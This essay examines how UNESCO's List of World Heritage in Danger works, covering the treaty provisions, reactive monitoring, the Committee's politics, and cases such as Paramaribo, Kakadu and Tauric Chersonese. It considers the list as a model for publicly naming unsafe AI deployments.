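# The List of World Heritage in Danger as a model for publicly listing unsafe AI deployments

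## What the World Heritage Danger List is

The List of World Heritage in Danger, or Danger List, is a public register of World Heritage sites that face serious threats. The World Heritage Committee, a body of 21 governments, keeps it under a treaty that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 1972. At the end of July 2026 the list held 58 sites, among them the old city of Aleppo in Syria, Saint-Sophia Cathedral in Kyiv and the Everglades in Florida. Listing carries no penalty. The Committee announces that a site is in danger, proposes remedies to the government responsible, and reviews the site every year until the danger has passed.

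A public list of unsafe AI deployments could work similarly. It would rely mainly on naming them and have little power to punish. A deployment here means an AI model as released or used in a particular product or setting. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the heritage procedure, starting with why governments let a committee of other governments judge their sites.

### The bargain

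States choose whether to join the Convention, and 196 have done so, according to Xinhua's *25 new properties added to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026). Each member state then decides which of its own places to put forward. Article 3 of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Convention Concerning the Protection of the World Cultural and Natural Heritage* (1972), leaves it to each state to identify the sites on its territory, and under Article 11(3) the Committee needs that state's consent before it can add one to the World Heritage List.

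A successful nomination brings prestige. The president of Comoros travelled to the Committee's July 2026 session in Busan, South Korea, to celebrate his country's first World Heritage site (ArtDependence, *UNESCO World Heritage*, 2026). *7 new UNESCO World Heritage Sites to explore this year* (Thomas, 2026) lists legal protection and access to conservation funding as further benefits. Governments also hope for tourism, which may be encouraged by coverage such as Thomas's article, published in a travel magazine on 29 July, the day the session ended.

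In exchange, states accept the duties in Articles 4 to 6. Under Article 4, each state recognises that protecting its heritage and handing it on to future generations is primarily its own responsibility, and promises to do all that its resources allow. Under Article 5, that involves taking heritage into account in planning, staffing a conservation service, studying the dangers, and adopting the necessary legal and financial measures. Under Article 6, states must help when the state with the site asks, and must not deliberately damage heritage on each other's territory.

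These promises are weak, because States undertake the measures in Article 5 only "in so far as possible, and as appropriate for each country", and Article 6 begins with full respect for their sovereignty. A government accused of breaking them could nearly always answer that it had done what it could. The Danger List avoids this problem because the Committee can list a site without finding that anyone broke a duty. It only has to judge the site's condition and the threats to it.

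### Who judges, and against what

The members of the Committee are states, not independent experts. A general assembly of all the states parties (the states that have joined the Convention) elects them for six years but asks them to step down voluntarily after four. Members should choose delegates with heritage qualifications. The Committee meets at least once a year, and its decisions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. It follows rules that it revises itself, UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the World Heritage Convention* (2023).

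The secretariat, UNESCO's World Heritage Centre in Paris, does much of the preparation. It collects information, corresponds with governments and prepares the meeting papers. Three advisory bodies provide expertise. ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, is a non-governmental organisation that covers cultural sites. IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, brings together governments, campaign groups and scientists. IUCN's *48th session of the World Heritage Committee* (2026) describes the organisation as the Committee's official adviser on nature. ICCROM, an intergovernmental centre in Rome, mainly trains conservators but also monitors cultural sites. All three attend meetings but cannot vote.

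The World Heritage Committee judges threats to a site by their effect on its Outstanding Universal Value, which UNESCO defines as cultural or natural significance so exceptional that it transcends national boundaries and matters to present and future generations of all humanity. That definition is too broad to measure damage against, but the Committee also adopts a written statement of each site's particular value when it puts the site on the World Heritage List. This statement is the key reference for protecting the site from then on. A new tower or mine counts as a threat to the extent that it harms the qualities in the statement. The baseline therefore exists before any dispute starts, and the government concerned has already argued for the site's value in its own nomination.

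### The grounds for listing

Under Article 11(4), the Committee must publish, whenever circumstances require, a list of World Heritage sites that need major conservation work and for which someone has requested assistance. The list must include an estimate of the cost of the work. A site qualifies only if it faces "serious and specific dangers". The examples in the Centre for International Law's text include large building projects, rapid urban or tourist development, abandonment, armed conflict, and natural disasters such as earthquakes and floods. In an urgent case, the Committee may add a site at any time and publicise the entry immediately.

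A site can be listed only if someone has requested assistance for it. The government is the obvious party to ask, but the Committee's guidelines also let any Committee member or the secretariat make the request. The assistance may be no more than the message of concern that the listing itself conveys. Under the Committee's interpretation, it can therefore list a site without the government's agreement, though several governments have disputed its right to do so.

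A site qualifies if it faces ascertained or potential danger. Ascertained danger is specific, proven and imminent. It might be serious deterioration of a historic town's buildings or town plan, or a steep fall in the numbers of a protected species in a nature reserve. The historic centre of Paramaribo, Suriname's capital, fits this description. The Committee listed it in July 2026 after new construction significantly altered the old urban landscape, according to UN News' *Conflict and crisis put six World Heritage sites at risk* (2026).

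Potential danger covers threats that could harm a site's essential characteristics but may not have done so yet, such as weakened legal protection, a planned development, a missing management plan, or the outbreak or threat of war. Tyre, an ancient city on the Lebanese coast, joined the list at the same session because continuing hostilities endanger its archaeological remains. The Committee can therefore act on a plan or a risk before damage occurs.

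The threat or its effects must also be correctable by human action. Sometimes an administrative decision is enough, as in the guidelines' example of cancelling a major public works project.

### What a listing brings, and what it does not

The Committee must immediately give public notice of a listing. It also adopts a description of the condition the site must reach to leave the list and a programme of corrective measures for getting it there, consulting the government on both as far as possible. It then reviews the site every year.

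Listing also brings some money. The Committee gives sites on the Danger List priority for assistance and reserves for them a significant part of the World Heritage Fund, which draws on contributions from the states parties. The sums are modest, with emergency grants limited to $75,000 per request. UNESCO can raise more from other sources. The United Nations puts the total for African heritage at over $34 million since 2020, though that figure also covers training and the preparation of nominations.

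A listed site keeps its World Heritage title, and neither the Convention nor the guidelines attach a fine or a trade measure to the listing. The system's penalties are for unpaid dues. A state behind on its contributions for the current and the previous year cannot stand for election to the Committee, and a state in arrears can receive only emergency assistance. A state that lets a listed site decay remains eligible for both election and assistance as long as it pays its dues.

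### An alarm and a reputational sanction

The Committee's list has come to serve two purposes that are easy to confuse, because the same entry can serve both.

As an alarm, a listing alerts other governments and donors that a site needs help. Article 11(4) suggests this purpose by referring to a cost estimate and a request for assistance, and UN News describes the purpose as mobilising international cooperation and technical support. Governments may want their own sites listed for this reason. Three of the six additions in July 2026 were new World Heritage sites that joined both lists at once under an emergency procedure: a group of castles in southern Lebanon, the archaeological site of Sebastia in the West Bank, and a landscape in South Sudan that hosts the largest known migration of land mammals.

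As a reputational sanction, a listing publicly identifies a failing so that other people's opinions will press those responsible to change their conduct. Vienna is a clear example. The Committee listed the city's historic centre in 2017, in a dispute over planned high-rise towers on the Heumarkt site, and removed it in July 2026. The fund gives preference to poor and post-conflict countries when money is short, so the listing probably mattered to Austria for the publicity rather than the help on offer. The local news site Vienna.at calls the Danger List the "Red List".

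Who asks for a listing often indicates which purpose it serves. Governments often request one when war threatens a site, but seldom when the threat is a building project they support. When it is such a project, pressure for a listing tends to come from the secretariat and the advisory bodies.

A listing can embarrass a state other than the one that nominated the site. DW's *UNESCO adds Lebanese, West Bank sites to endangered list* (2026) reports that Israel rejected the listing of a Lebanese castle and of the West Bank site, neither of which it had nominated. At Tauric Chersonese, an ancient city in Crimea that Ukraine nominated, UNESCO and the UN's satellite centre documented new construction and large excavations under Russian occupation. That entry is both a call for help for Ukraine and an accusation against Russia.

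A listing that brings in money and conservators has worked as an alarm, but this doesn't show whether shame can change the plans of a government that wants to build. An AI list would presumably have to rely on shame as a sanction, since large developers are not short of money or engineers. If so, the listings that governments resisted are better evidence of whether an AI list would work than the ones they requested.

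### The order of escalation

Listing usually comes late in a longer process. The guidelines give the Committee several options and no fixed timetable, but the normal order is as follows.

1. The secretariat writes to the government. When it hears from another source that a site has seriously deteriorated, it checks the information with the state as far as it can and asks for comments.
2. The advisory bodies give their view, and the secretariat puts the whole file before the Committee as a state-of-conservation report. The Committee may close the matter, or it may ask the government to put things right within a reasonable time.
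3. If the facts are still unclear, the Committee can send a reactive monitoring mission, a visit to the site by UNESCO staff and the advisory bodies.
4. The Committee warns that it will consider a listing unless the government acts. The guidelines do not set this out as a separate step. It has grown up in practice.
5. The Committee places the site on the Danger List, by a two-thirds vote.
6. The Committee deletes the site from the World Heritage List altogether, again by two-thirds and only after consulting the state. This is for sites that have lost the qualities that earned them the title, or whose government failed to carry out corrective measures it had promised at nomination. It has happened three times.

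The Committee can skip steps. It went straight to the fifth step for the emergency additions of July 2026. It also removed an antelope reserve in Oman, one of the three deleted sites, from the World Heritage List without ever having placed it on the Danger List.

A little under 5% of World Heritage sites are now officially in danger. When the July 2026 session opened, there were 1,248 World Heritage sites, and the Committee had the condition of 147 of them on its agenda, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO World Heritage Committee opens annual session in S. Korea's Busan* (2026). The Danger List had 53 sites in May. The session added six and removed Vienna, which makes 58, of which 43 are cultural and 15 natural. The Committee also inscribed 25 new sites on the World Heritage List, bringing its total to 1,273. Vienna.at, using a slightly earlier Danger List total of 56, attributed half of the listings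 to armed conflict.

The 147 sites on the Committee's agenda are a better indication of pressure on governments than the number on the Danger List. The Committee has to review every site on the Danger List each year, so about 53 of the 147 were already on it. The Committee was also examining about 94 sites that were not on the list.

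## How threats to a site are monitored and reported

Sites reach the Committee's yearly agenda through reactive monitoring, in which UNESCO's World Heritage Centre and the advisory bodies report on places under threat. Periodic reporting, a separate process, covers every World Heritage site, but only about once every six years, and governments and site managers fill in the questionnaire themselves. *Managing World Heritage* (Badman, De Marco and colleagues, 2026), a manual that UNESCO published with the three advisory bodies, describes reactive monitoring as more ad hoc. Reactive monitoring focuses on the threat that caught the Committee's attention and should stop once the situation improves.

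### One cycle, from first notice to draft decision

Ideally, the government starts the cycle. Paragraph 172 of the Operational Guidelines asks a state to tell the Committee about any major restoration or new construction in the site, its buffer zone or its wider setting that may affect the site's Outstanding Universal Value. The state should give notice as early as possible, before any decision that would be hard to reverse, so that the advisory bodies can suggest changes while the project is still being planned.

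It is not clear whether states are obliged to give this notice. Badman and colleagues call it a requirement of the Convention, but they also report that the paragraph only "invites" states to give it. According to ICOMOS's *World Heritage*, the organisation's description of its own work, the guidelines "encourage" states to do so. Neither source mentions any consequence for a government that fails to give notice.

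If the government does not report a project, someone else can alert the World Heritage Centre, which then checks the information with the government and asks for details. For a cultural site, the Centre also asks ICOMOS for a technical review, in which experts study the plans without visiting the site and advise on how to avoid harm. ICOMOS completes over 100 of these reviews a year and does not publish them. It sends its comments to the Centre, which passes them to the government, and the public learns of them only if a later report to the Committee mentions them.

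The matter may end with that exchange. It enters the formal process, which has fixed deadlines, only if the threat is serious enough to harm the site's Outstanding Universal Value, its integrity (roughly, its completeness) or its authenticity. The deadlines below are for the July 2026 session and are based on dates given by ICOMOS and by Badman and colleagues.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Governments report on sites where the Committee has asked for a report |
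| 1 February 2026 | Governments report on sites already on the Danger List and on sites facing urgent new threats |
| Before the session | The Centre and the advisory bodies draft their own reports, review each other's drafts and publish them with the meeting papers |
| 19 to 29 July 2026 | The Committee examines the reports and adopts its decisions |
| One or two years later | Governments report back on what they have done |

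"State-of-conservation report" can mean either the government's report or the one that the Centre and the advisory bodies write for the Committee. The report for the Committee is short. It describes the site's condition, gives the experts' analysis and ends with a draft decision, which the Committee can change. The draft decision may ask the government to take particular measures by a particular date. The experts draw on the government's report, any site visits and technical reviews, and information from third parties.

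### Who can visit the site

When the Committee has little recent information about a site, it can ask the government to invite a reactive monitoring mission. The government can refuse, and neither ICOMOS nor Badman and colleagues describe any way for a mission to enter without an invitation. The Committee can still list the site as in danger based on other evidence.

The World Heritage Fund pays for these missions, so a poor country need not refuse one because of cost. ICOMOS chooses its experts from its own members, usually from the site's region but not its country. Under paragraph 173 of the guidelines, the team looks for new threats and for improvements since the last report, checks whether the government has acted on earlier decisions, and assesses any damage to the site's value. Colleagues at each institution involved review the draft, and the government may then point out factual errors.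 UNESCO publishes the result before the Committee meets.

A government can also request an advisory mission at any time, without waiting for the Committee, and usually pays for it. Advisory missions often deal with a single large project, which makes them well suited to early advice, but they are voluntary.

The Committee meets once a year, so a mission that it requests one July will usually inform its decision the following July at the earliest. If a threat comes to light just after a session, almost two years may pass before the Committee considers a mission's findings.

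### How many sites the Committee reviews

IUCN helped draft nearly 50 of the reports on the 147 sites up for review by the Committee in July 2026, including 15 on sites already on the Danger List (IUCN 2026). ICOMOS presumably worked on most of the other hundred or so.

Recent figures don't support the claim by Badman and colleagues that the number of sites under review is continuously increasing. The Committee examined 154 sites in 2017, according to ArchDaily, an architecture website, when the World Heritage List had 1,073 entries. The List now has 1,273, and the share under review has fallen from about 14% to under 12%. IUCN's *Monitoring the future of natural World Heritage* (2025) reports that the Convention's procedures regularly monitor only half of natural sites.

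However, Badman and colleagues count 147 states that have been through reactive monitoring over the years, or 86% of the 170 states with World Heritage sites (the match with the 147 sites is a coincidence). Being monitored is therefore probably not much of a disgrace, which may make it easier for governments to cooperate at this stage. But it also means that most of the reputational pressure has to come from the possibility of a listing.

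### Evidence that does not depend on the government

The IUCN World Heritage Outlook is one of two sources of evidence that go beyond what governments tell the advisory bodies and the Committee. Published by IUCN since 2014, it rates the prospects of every natural World Heritage site as good, good with some concerns, of significant concern, or critical. Governments do not have to request it, and the Committee does not vote on it.

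The fourth and latest edition came out in 2025 and covers 271 sites. According to IUCN's *Global outlook*, 165 of them (61%) were in the two better categories, 88 (33%) were of significant concern and 17 (6%) were critical. IUCN lacked the data to rate one site, in Russia. Among the 228 sites with results from all four editions, the share with a positive outlook was 63% in 2014, 62% in 2020 and 57% in 2025. Between the last two editions, 27 sites got worse and 13 got better.

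IUCN rated 105 natural sites as critical or of significant concern in 2025, but the Danger List held only 15 natural sites after the July 2026 session. Some of this gap is legitimate. A site can go on the list only if human action can correct the threat, and the most widespread threat in the Outlook is climate change, which no government can stop alone. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

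The Outlook is a limited check on the system. IUCN also helps write the reports that go to the Committee, so the Outlook and those reports are not independent of each other, even if both are independent of the government. And the Outlook leaves out purely cultural sites, which make up most of the Danger List.

The other source is satellite imagery. UNESCO has worked for more than ten years with UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, at first on heritage damage in Iraq and Syria. UNESCO and UNOSAT's *UNESCO-United Nations Satellite Centre Partnership for Heritage Monitoring* dates the formal agreement to 2015 and reports over 800 analyses in the past three years, covering more than 4,000 heritage sites in over 20 countries. That is over three times the number of World Heritage sites, so most of the sites covered must not be on the World Heritage List.

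Analysts compare images from different dates to detect structural damage to buildings, digging at archaeological sites and changes in vegetation or land use, including in areas that nobody can reach. The images do not show interiors, façades or museum collections, so analysts need information from the ground for those.

Ukraine is responsible under the Convention for Tauric Chersonese, in Crimea, but has not controlled the site since the Russian occupation began, and an invitation from Kyiv would not get a mission past the occupying authorities. Satellite images have provided some of the missing information since 2014. According to ArtDependence's *Facing Major Threats, Six New Sites join UNESCO's List of World Heritage in Danger* (2026), the Committee relied on these images when it found significant damage to the site's authenticity and integrity.

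Ukraine still had to write its own report, which its national commission for UNESCO did in January 2026 using satellite data and verified reports, according to ZMINA's *UNESCO adds Tauric Chersonese in temporarily occupied Crimea to "in danger" heritage list*. KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv, says the report describes a "historical and archaeological park" with new museums and religious buildings, an open-air theatre on top of ancient ruins, and tens of thousands of finds reportedly taken away. Satellite images can show the theatre but not what happened to the finds, so that allegation has to rest on other evidence.

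The Committee listed Chersonese about twelve years after the satellite monitoring began. Some of the damage is no doubt more recent than 2014, but clear images evidently did not lead to a quick decision.

An AI list could use something similar to satellite monitoring, though this is an inference from the heritage case and not an existing proposal. Outsiders can test a publicly available model without its developer's help. Their tests, like satellite images, would show only what is visible from outside, so they would reveal how the model behaves but not how the company trained it or what its staff already knew.

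### Paramaribo, a case where the warnings came in time

The historic inner city of Paramaribo became a World Heritage site in 2002 for its wooden architecture and a colonial street plan that has hardly changed in centuries. It went on the Danger List in July 2026 because of a new assembly hall for Suriname's parliament and the Yogh parking garage.

Stephen Fokké, the site manager, and Vidya Narain, secretary general of the national UNESCO commission, resigned over the project while the hall was still being built, according to De Brief's *Suriname in danger of losing UNESCO Heritage Site*, an undated newsletter item. Fokké was apparently back in his post by 23 July 2026, when Nieuws.nl's *Historische binnenstad Paramaribo is nu bedreigd werelderfgoed* (2026) quoted him as site manager confirming the listing.

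UNESCO had also made recommendations, but the public works minister, Stephen Tsang, told parliament on 23 June 2026 that the builders had not followed them, as Starnieuws' *Tsang wil onderzoek naar UNESCO-risico voor historisch Paramaribo* (2026) reports. He said the garage was about 95% complete when he took office and the hall had already reached roof height. As a member of parliament, he had asked about the hall several times and never received a clear answer. He wanted an investigation carried out jointly with parliament, for which the hall was built.

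Tsang had an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors, but Rachel Deekman, the acting director of Suriname's built-heritage foundation, agrees with him on the main point. She said the listing was no surprise after a long period in which UNESCO's repeated recommendations had not been sufficiently followed (Starnieuws' *SGES* (2026)).

According to ArtDependence's summary of the decision, the Committee first praised Suriname for drawing up new management plans, strengthening the institutions in charge and working to prevent fires. But Suriname had also let several construction projects go ahead without regard to the Committee's recommendations and without a heritage impact assessment, a study of how a project would affect a site's value. The Committee found that the hall and the garage had caused a significant loss of authenticity and integrity, and treated them as a proven threat.

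Suriname's government thus made progress on conservation plans and institutions in the same period that the two buildings went up. A monitoring system that gave these much weight could have rated the site as improving.

The site manager knew about the hall, UNESCO had commented on it and at least one member of parliament was asking questions, but the procedure had no way to halt the work while the Committee considered the case. By the time the Committee voted, it was too late to change the design, and Suriname faced the harder question of what to do about two nearly finished buildings. UNESCO has since offered technical support with this, and the government's next report is due in February 2027 (Gallant, 2026, *UNESCO biedt technische ondersteuning om historische binnenstad Paramaribo van bedreigde erfgoedlijst te krijgen*).

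The yearly cycle was too slow for a parking garage, and it would be far too slow if the procedure were copied for AI, because developers often replace models within months.

### What the reports leave out

Governments supply much of the evidence about their own conduct. A government decides whether to announce a project, writes the main report on the site's condition, invites the mission and checks the mission's draft for errors. Even a complaint from an outsider goes to the government for comment before the experts use it. Each step is reasonable, because governments have the files and know the site, and a false accusation would damage the Committee's standing. But together the steps give a government that is causing the problem several chances to delay or soften the account.

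UNESCO's records suggest that it seldom identifies the government as the problem in its reports. Between 1972 and 2018, it recorded governance as a threat at only 6% of 238 natural and mixed sites. Seven of those sites were in emerging economies, seven in developing economies and none in an advanced economy. UNESCO much more often recorded failings in local management, such as an inadequate management plan. It rarely covered pressures at higher levels, such as an industry lobbying a national government to weaken a site's protection.

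The 6% counts only what UNESCO recorded, and the true figure is unknown. IUCN's Outlook offers a rough comparison, though it rates protection and management, which are narrower than governance. It found them less than effective at half of all natural sites in 2025. UNESCO's count includes no advanced economies, which is harder to accept as accurate because rich countries also have mining companies, property developers and ministers who want to please them.

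## How the Committee decides which sites to list

The draft decision on a site in serious trouble may propose adding it to the Danger List. The 21 governments on the Committee can adopt the draft, soften it or drop the proposal. *Capturing the Supra-State* (Brumann, 2022) describes in detail how they do this. Brumann, an anthropologist who had observed five earlier sessions in person, worked through the recordings of the July 2021 session, which the Committee held by video during the pandemic.

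### From draft to decision

The Committee adopts most drafts unchanged and without debate, usually on the experts' stricter terms. It discusses a site only if the experts have proposed listing it or a Committee member asks for a discussion well before the session.

When the Committee opens a draft decision for debate, the secretariat and the advisory bodies present the case. Members then speak and can propose amendments. Some amendments come from the government whose site is under discussion. In 2021, Australia and Pakistan both inadvertently revealed that they had written amendments that other states submitted for them. A government is supposed to answer questions about its own site without arguing for it, but chairs now mostly let it argue. If it has a seat on the Committee, it can also vote on the decision. In 2021, campaign groups got two minutes or less to speak, and only after the Committee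 had decided.

The chair usually looks for consensus and adopts the text once nobody objects, and formal votes are rare. Because a listing needs a two-thirds vote, a government can keep its site off the Danger List with the support of eight members, even if all 21 vote. Nobody can appeal against the result.

Members may be tougher in private than in public. In 2021 the Committee held a secret ballot on whether to delete Liverpool's historic docks from the World Heritage List. Deletion also requires a two-thirds majority. Eight members had spoken in favour of keeping Liverpool on the list, but only five voted that way the next morning. Deletion passed with 13 of 18 valid votes, one more than it needed, and would have failed if all eight had voted as they spoke. The Committee usually decides by consensus after open debate, which probably favours the government under scrutiny because members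 seem less willing to oppose it in public.

### How far the Committee departs from expert advice

The Committee does not have to follow its experts' advice. It wrote guidelines that commit it to decisions based on "objective and scientific considerations", but nobody enforces them. Ambassadors to UNESCO, rather than heritage specialists, usually head the delegations. In 2021, Ethiopia's delegation and others repeatedly said that expert drafts do not bind a sovereign Committee.

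The experts proposed seven sites for the Danger List that year, including Venice and the Great Barrier Reef, and the Committee listed none of them. Its only addition was a mining landscape in Romania, whose government had asked for the listing.

Budapest was one of the seven. The Hungarian government was rebuilding the castle hill, partly by guesswork, although the Committee had demanded in 2019 that construction stop. The Committee deplored the damage but praised a new ban on tall buildings in the city centre, though the ban exempted a tower already under construction. Hungary, Australia and Russia all had sites among the seven and were members of the Committee at the time.

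Committee members have come to treat a listing as a finding of negligence, as their debate on a nature reserve shared by Benin, Burkina Faso and Niger shows. Guards had withdrawn from areas where terrorist groups were operating, so the reserve seemed clearly in danger. Members hesitated to list it because the three governments were not to blame, although blame is irrelevant under Article 11(4). This view of listing gives members a reason to spare blameless governments, in addition to their diplomatic reasons for sparing negligent ones.

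Some of those reasons are exchanges of support between countries. The head of Spain's delegation confirmed in a press interview that he had backed Australia over the Great Barrier Reef in return for Australian support for a site in Madrid. ICOMOS did not consider that site ready for the World Heritage List. The Committee also debated several draft decisions that did not propose a listing, and it never made the demands in them stricter.

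Brumann's evidence on these points comes from one unusual session. The Committee still lists sites because of construction, as it did with Paramaribo in July 2026, though at the same session it took Vienna off the list against expert advice. Brumann dates the change to 2010, when a majority of members began to rewrite drafts the way the governments concerned wanted. The record for natural sites fits this account less neatly, since danger listings of those sites fell by nearly a third between 2001 and 2008 and then returned to their earlier level.

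*The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, by Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, covers a longer period but a different kind of decision. It compares the experts' advice with the Committee's verdict on 290 nominations to the World Heritage List from 2003 to 2012. The Committee accepted 154 of the 159 nominations that the experts recommended. The experts advised against immediately accepting the other 131, but the Committee gave 89 of these (68%) a better result than advised, including 59 that it accepted immediately. It was harsher than the experts only seven times.

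A seat on the Committee raised a country's chance of such an upgrade by about 15 percentage points, although this result is only weakly significant and disappears in some versions of the analysis. Dependence on tourism was a more reliable predictor. Countries with larger delegations also did better, but governments know the experts' advice before the session and may choose their delegations accordingly. In debate, members were more likely to support their own former colonies and countries that vote as they do at the UN General Assembly. Trade between a member and the country under discussion made no detectable difference.

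These nominations were requests for an honour, whereas most governments want to avoid a danger listing. In both cases, however, the government concerned wants the Committee to be more lenient than the experts, and the same members decide. The pattern probably applies to danger listings too, but Bertacchini and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether a state must consent

In the late 1990s Australia fought a listing with a political campaign and a legal argument. It claimed that the Committee cannot put a site on the Danger List without the consent of the country where the site is located.

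The site was Kakadu National Park, which joined the World Heritage List in 1981. Its World Heritage boundary left out three mining areas, and a company planned to open a uranium mine, Jabiluka, in one of them. The Mirarr, the traditional Aboriginal owners, appealed to the Committee, and scientists and conservation groups warned it about the mine.

In June 1998 the Committee decided to send a mission, led by its own chairperson, according to Affolder's *Democratising or Demonising the World Heritage Convention?*. The mission found "severe ascertained and potential dangers", according to *Jabiluka* (Green, 1999), an article in a campaigning newspaper. Either kind of danger would have been enough for a listing, and all three advisory bodies supported listing the site.

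Australia lobbied hard, and the Committee gave it until 15 April 1999 to report on how it was dealing with the threats to Kakadu. The Australian Government's formal reply, *Australia's Kakadu* (1999), set out its position on listing. The Committee also called an extraordinary session for July 1999 to decide whether to list Kakadu immediately, according to the decision reproduced in WISE Uranium Project's *World Heritage Commitee*.

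The Committee did not list Kakadu. Delegates said they did not want anyone to see the prospect of a listing as a threat or punishment, according to Litton (2011), in *The World Heritage "In Danger" Listing as a Taking*. The Committee again decided against listing the park at its session in Cairns, Australia, the following year. By then the experts may also have softened their position. The Wilderness Society, an Australian campaign group, accused IUCN of abandoning its opposition to mining in World Heritage areas, according to a trade-press report, *Jabiluka should not threaten Kakadu, says World Heritage Committee*.

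By 2001 the mining company had nevertheless agreed to stop work until the Mirarr gave their consent. The Committee's scrutiny was only one of the pressures on the company. Green Left's *World Heritage Committee caves in on Kakadu* describes how campaigners turned to the company's shareholders and to the courts after the July 1999 decision.

Whether the Committee can list a site without the consent of the state concerned depends on how one reads Article 11(4), which limits the Danger List to sites "for which assistance has been requested". The treaty does not specify who has to make the request. Australia held that a listing needs the state's approval. The drafting history gives this view some support, as Litton notes that an expert meeting in 1969 proposed that the international authority should step in only at a state's specific request. Article 7 also describes international protection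 as a system for supporting states in their own efforts, and it is odd to call a listing support when the state has refused it. The United States and Nepal have also argued that consent is necessary.

The Committee's view, set out in a 2003 legal paper, is that the request need not come from a state. The treaty's wording supports this. Article 11(3) requires a state's consent for the World Heritage List, but the next paragraph, on the Danger List, does not. That paragraph also lets the Committee add a site "at any time, in case of urgent need". Under Article 11(6) (printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), the Committee must consult the state before it refuses a request for listing, but the article does not require it to consult before granting one.

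Some lawyers see the listing of Dubrovnik in 1991, during the war in Croatia, and a 1994 change to the guidelines as signs that the Committee does not need a state's consent to list a site, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Great Barrier Reef and the List of World Heritage in Danger* (2024).

The text favors the Committee's position that consent is not required, since the drafters required consent one paragraph earlier and could have done so again. The Committee's argument is weaker when it relies on the guidelines, which allow any Committee member or the secretariat to request assistance. States never signed or ratified the guidelines, so the Committee is in effect relying on its own account of its powers.

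Since Kakadu, the Committee has generally treated a government's consent as unnecessary. It listed Cologne Cathedral, Dresden's Elbe Valley and Liverpool, although the German and British governments resisted. But a government can still seek the eight votes needed to block a listing, and in 2021 the Committee listed no site against its government's wishes.

Companies as well as governments have an interest in consent. Litton is mainly concerned about companies that hold valid permits and may lose a project because of a listing. He argues for procedural safeguards before the Committee decides, and thinks that court review afterwards would cause more problems than it solved.

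### Which sites the Committee lists, and who asks

The Committee made 91 listings between 1978 and 2017, not counting sites that it later deleted from the World Heritage List. Researchers have used the official records to code each listing by its main cause and by who asked for it. War and civil unrest account for about 40%. Development projects come second, with roughly 30% to 40% of the listings since 1990.

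Governments themselves asked for about a quarter of the listings. The advisory bodies, often together with the secretariat, asked for another quarter, and monitoring missions asked for about a fifth. The Committee proposed slightly more than a fifth on its own initiative. The rest came from UNESCO's director-general or an unknown source.

The reasons for listing a site differ sharply depending on who requested it. Only 8% of the listings that governments requested concerned development projects, compared with 44% of those requested by missions, the secretariat and the advisory bodies. Governments most often requested listing because of war. This is the best evidence that the list serves as both an alarm and a sanction.

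In the same records, 89% of listings involved a state that had no seat on the Committee when the Committee listed its site, which is close to what chance would produce. The Committee has 21 seats and the Convention had 194 member states in 2021, so about 89% of them had no seat. The Convention had fewer member states in earlier decades, when a larger share of them could sit on the Committee at once, so a modest advantage for Committee members is still possible.

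The records also cover only the sites the Committee listed, so they leave out every case in which a government successfully opposed a listing. Researchers need a different source for the sites the Committee passed over.

### Threatened sites that stay off the list

Researchers looked for threatened sites that had never been on the Danger List, using data on 238 natural and mixed sites from 1972 to 2019. They scored each site's "threat intensity", which reflects how often the Committee deliberated on threats to it. Their threshold was 23.2, the lowest score among sites that had been on the Danger List. Forty-one other sites had reached this threshold, and the researchers call them "technically in danger". Only 30 of the 238 sites had ever been on the Danger List, so by this measure more than half of the threatened sites had never been on it.

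The score measures attention rather than damage. A site with persistent campaigners will come up often, while a remote site that nobody reports on may be in worse condition and score almost nothing. The Committee's decisions also partly determine the score, which is meant to help assess those decisions. The yearly review of listed sites raises their scores, and an unlisted site's score rises when its government resists a listing for several years, because the site stays on the agenda. The threshold depends on a single listed site, the one the Committee discussed least.

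A more reliable finding is that 27 of the 41 sites had come up for listing more than once, so the case for listing them does not rest on the score alone. IUCN's Outlook, which rates the condition of sites rather than the Committee's interest in them, indicates an even larger gap. Völkerrechtsblog also cites research showing that only a fraction of seriously endangered sites reach the list and that geopolitical inequalities affect how the Committee uses it.

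The exact number is therefore doubtful, but there is no doubt that many threatened sites are unlisted. The problem extends beyond poor countries with weak institutions. The 41 include the Great Barrier Reef, the Three Parallel Rivers of Yunnan in China and the Western Caucasus in Russia.

### The case for letting governments decide

There is a serious argument for letting the Committee decide instead of the experts. Zacharias, in *The UNESCO Regime for the Protection of World Heritage*, points out that the experts are not democratically accountable to the citizens of the member states. Committee members at least represent governments and were elected by other governments. Zacharias does not treat this as decisive, because an institution with more independence from governments may be more effective, and effectiveness is also a source of legitimacy.

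The reaction to Yellowstone's listing suggests that a panel of experts would be easier to attack than a committee of governments. The Committee put the park on the Danger List in 1995, partly because of a planned gold and copper mine nearby. United States officials had asked for the mission to the park, and the Committee stated that whether to permit the mine was entirely a domestic decision. Affolder recounts that American critics still portrayed the listing as interference by foreigners and environmentalists.

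Some decisions also involve political questions that ecological expertise cannot settle, such as how much habitat a country may give up for electricity. In 2021 the experts wanted to delete Selous Game Reserve in Tanzania from the World Heritage List because of a dam whose reservoir would cover 1,250 square kilometres. Ethiopia's delegate objected that nobody could ask poor countries to stay poor. Uganda's delegate pointed out that IUCN, in its 1982 evaluation, had not objected to an earlier plan for a dam there. The Committee kept the reserve on the World Heritage List.

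The defence works best for trade-offs of this kind. It works less well when members avoid a listing by playing down the danger, as they did with Budapest, because being elected does not make them better judges of whether construction has damaged a site. Members are also only weakly accountable to the general assembly, which elects them but cannot formally instruct them or hold them to promises they made before the election.

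Political decisions may also weaken the list itself. Litton argues that governments comply mainly because they see the Committee as neutral and expert. If so, each time members give up a listing in a political deal, a government can more easily dismiss the next one.

### Why comparing listed and unlisted sites misleads

Comparing threatened sites that the Committee listed with those it did not is not a fair test of whether listing works, because the two groups differ in other ways. The listed sites include many in war zones and many whose governments asked for help. The unlisted sites include those whose governments had allies on the Committee or made concessions just in time to avoid listing.

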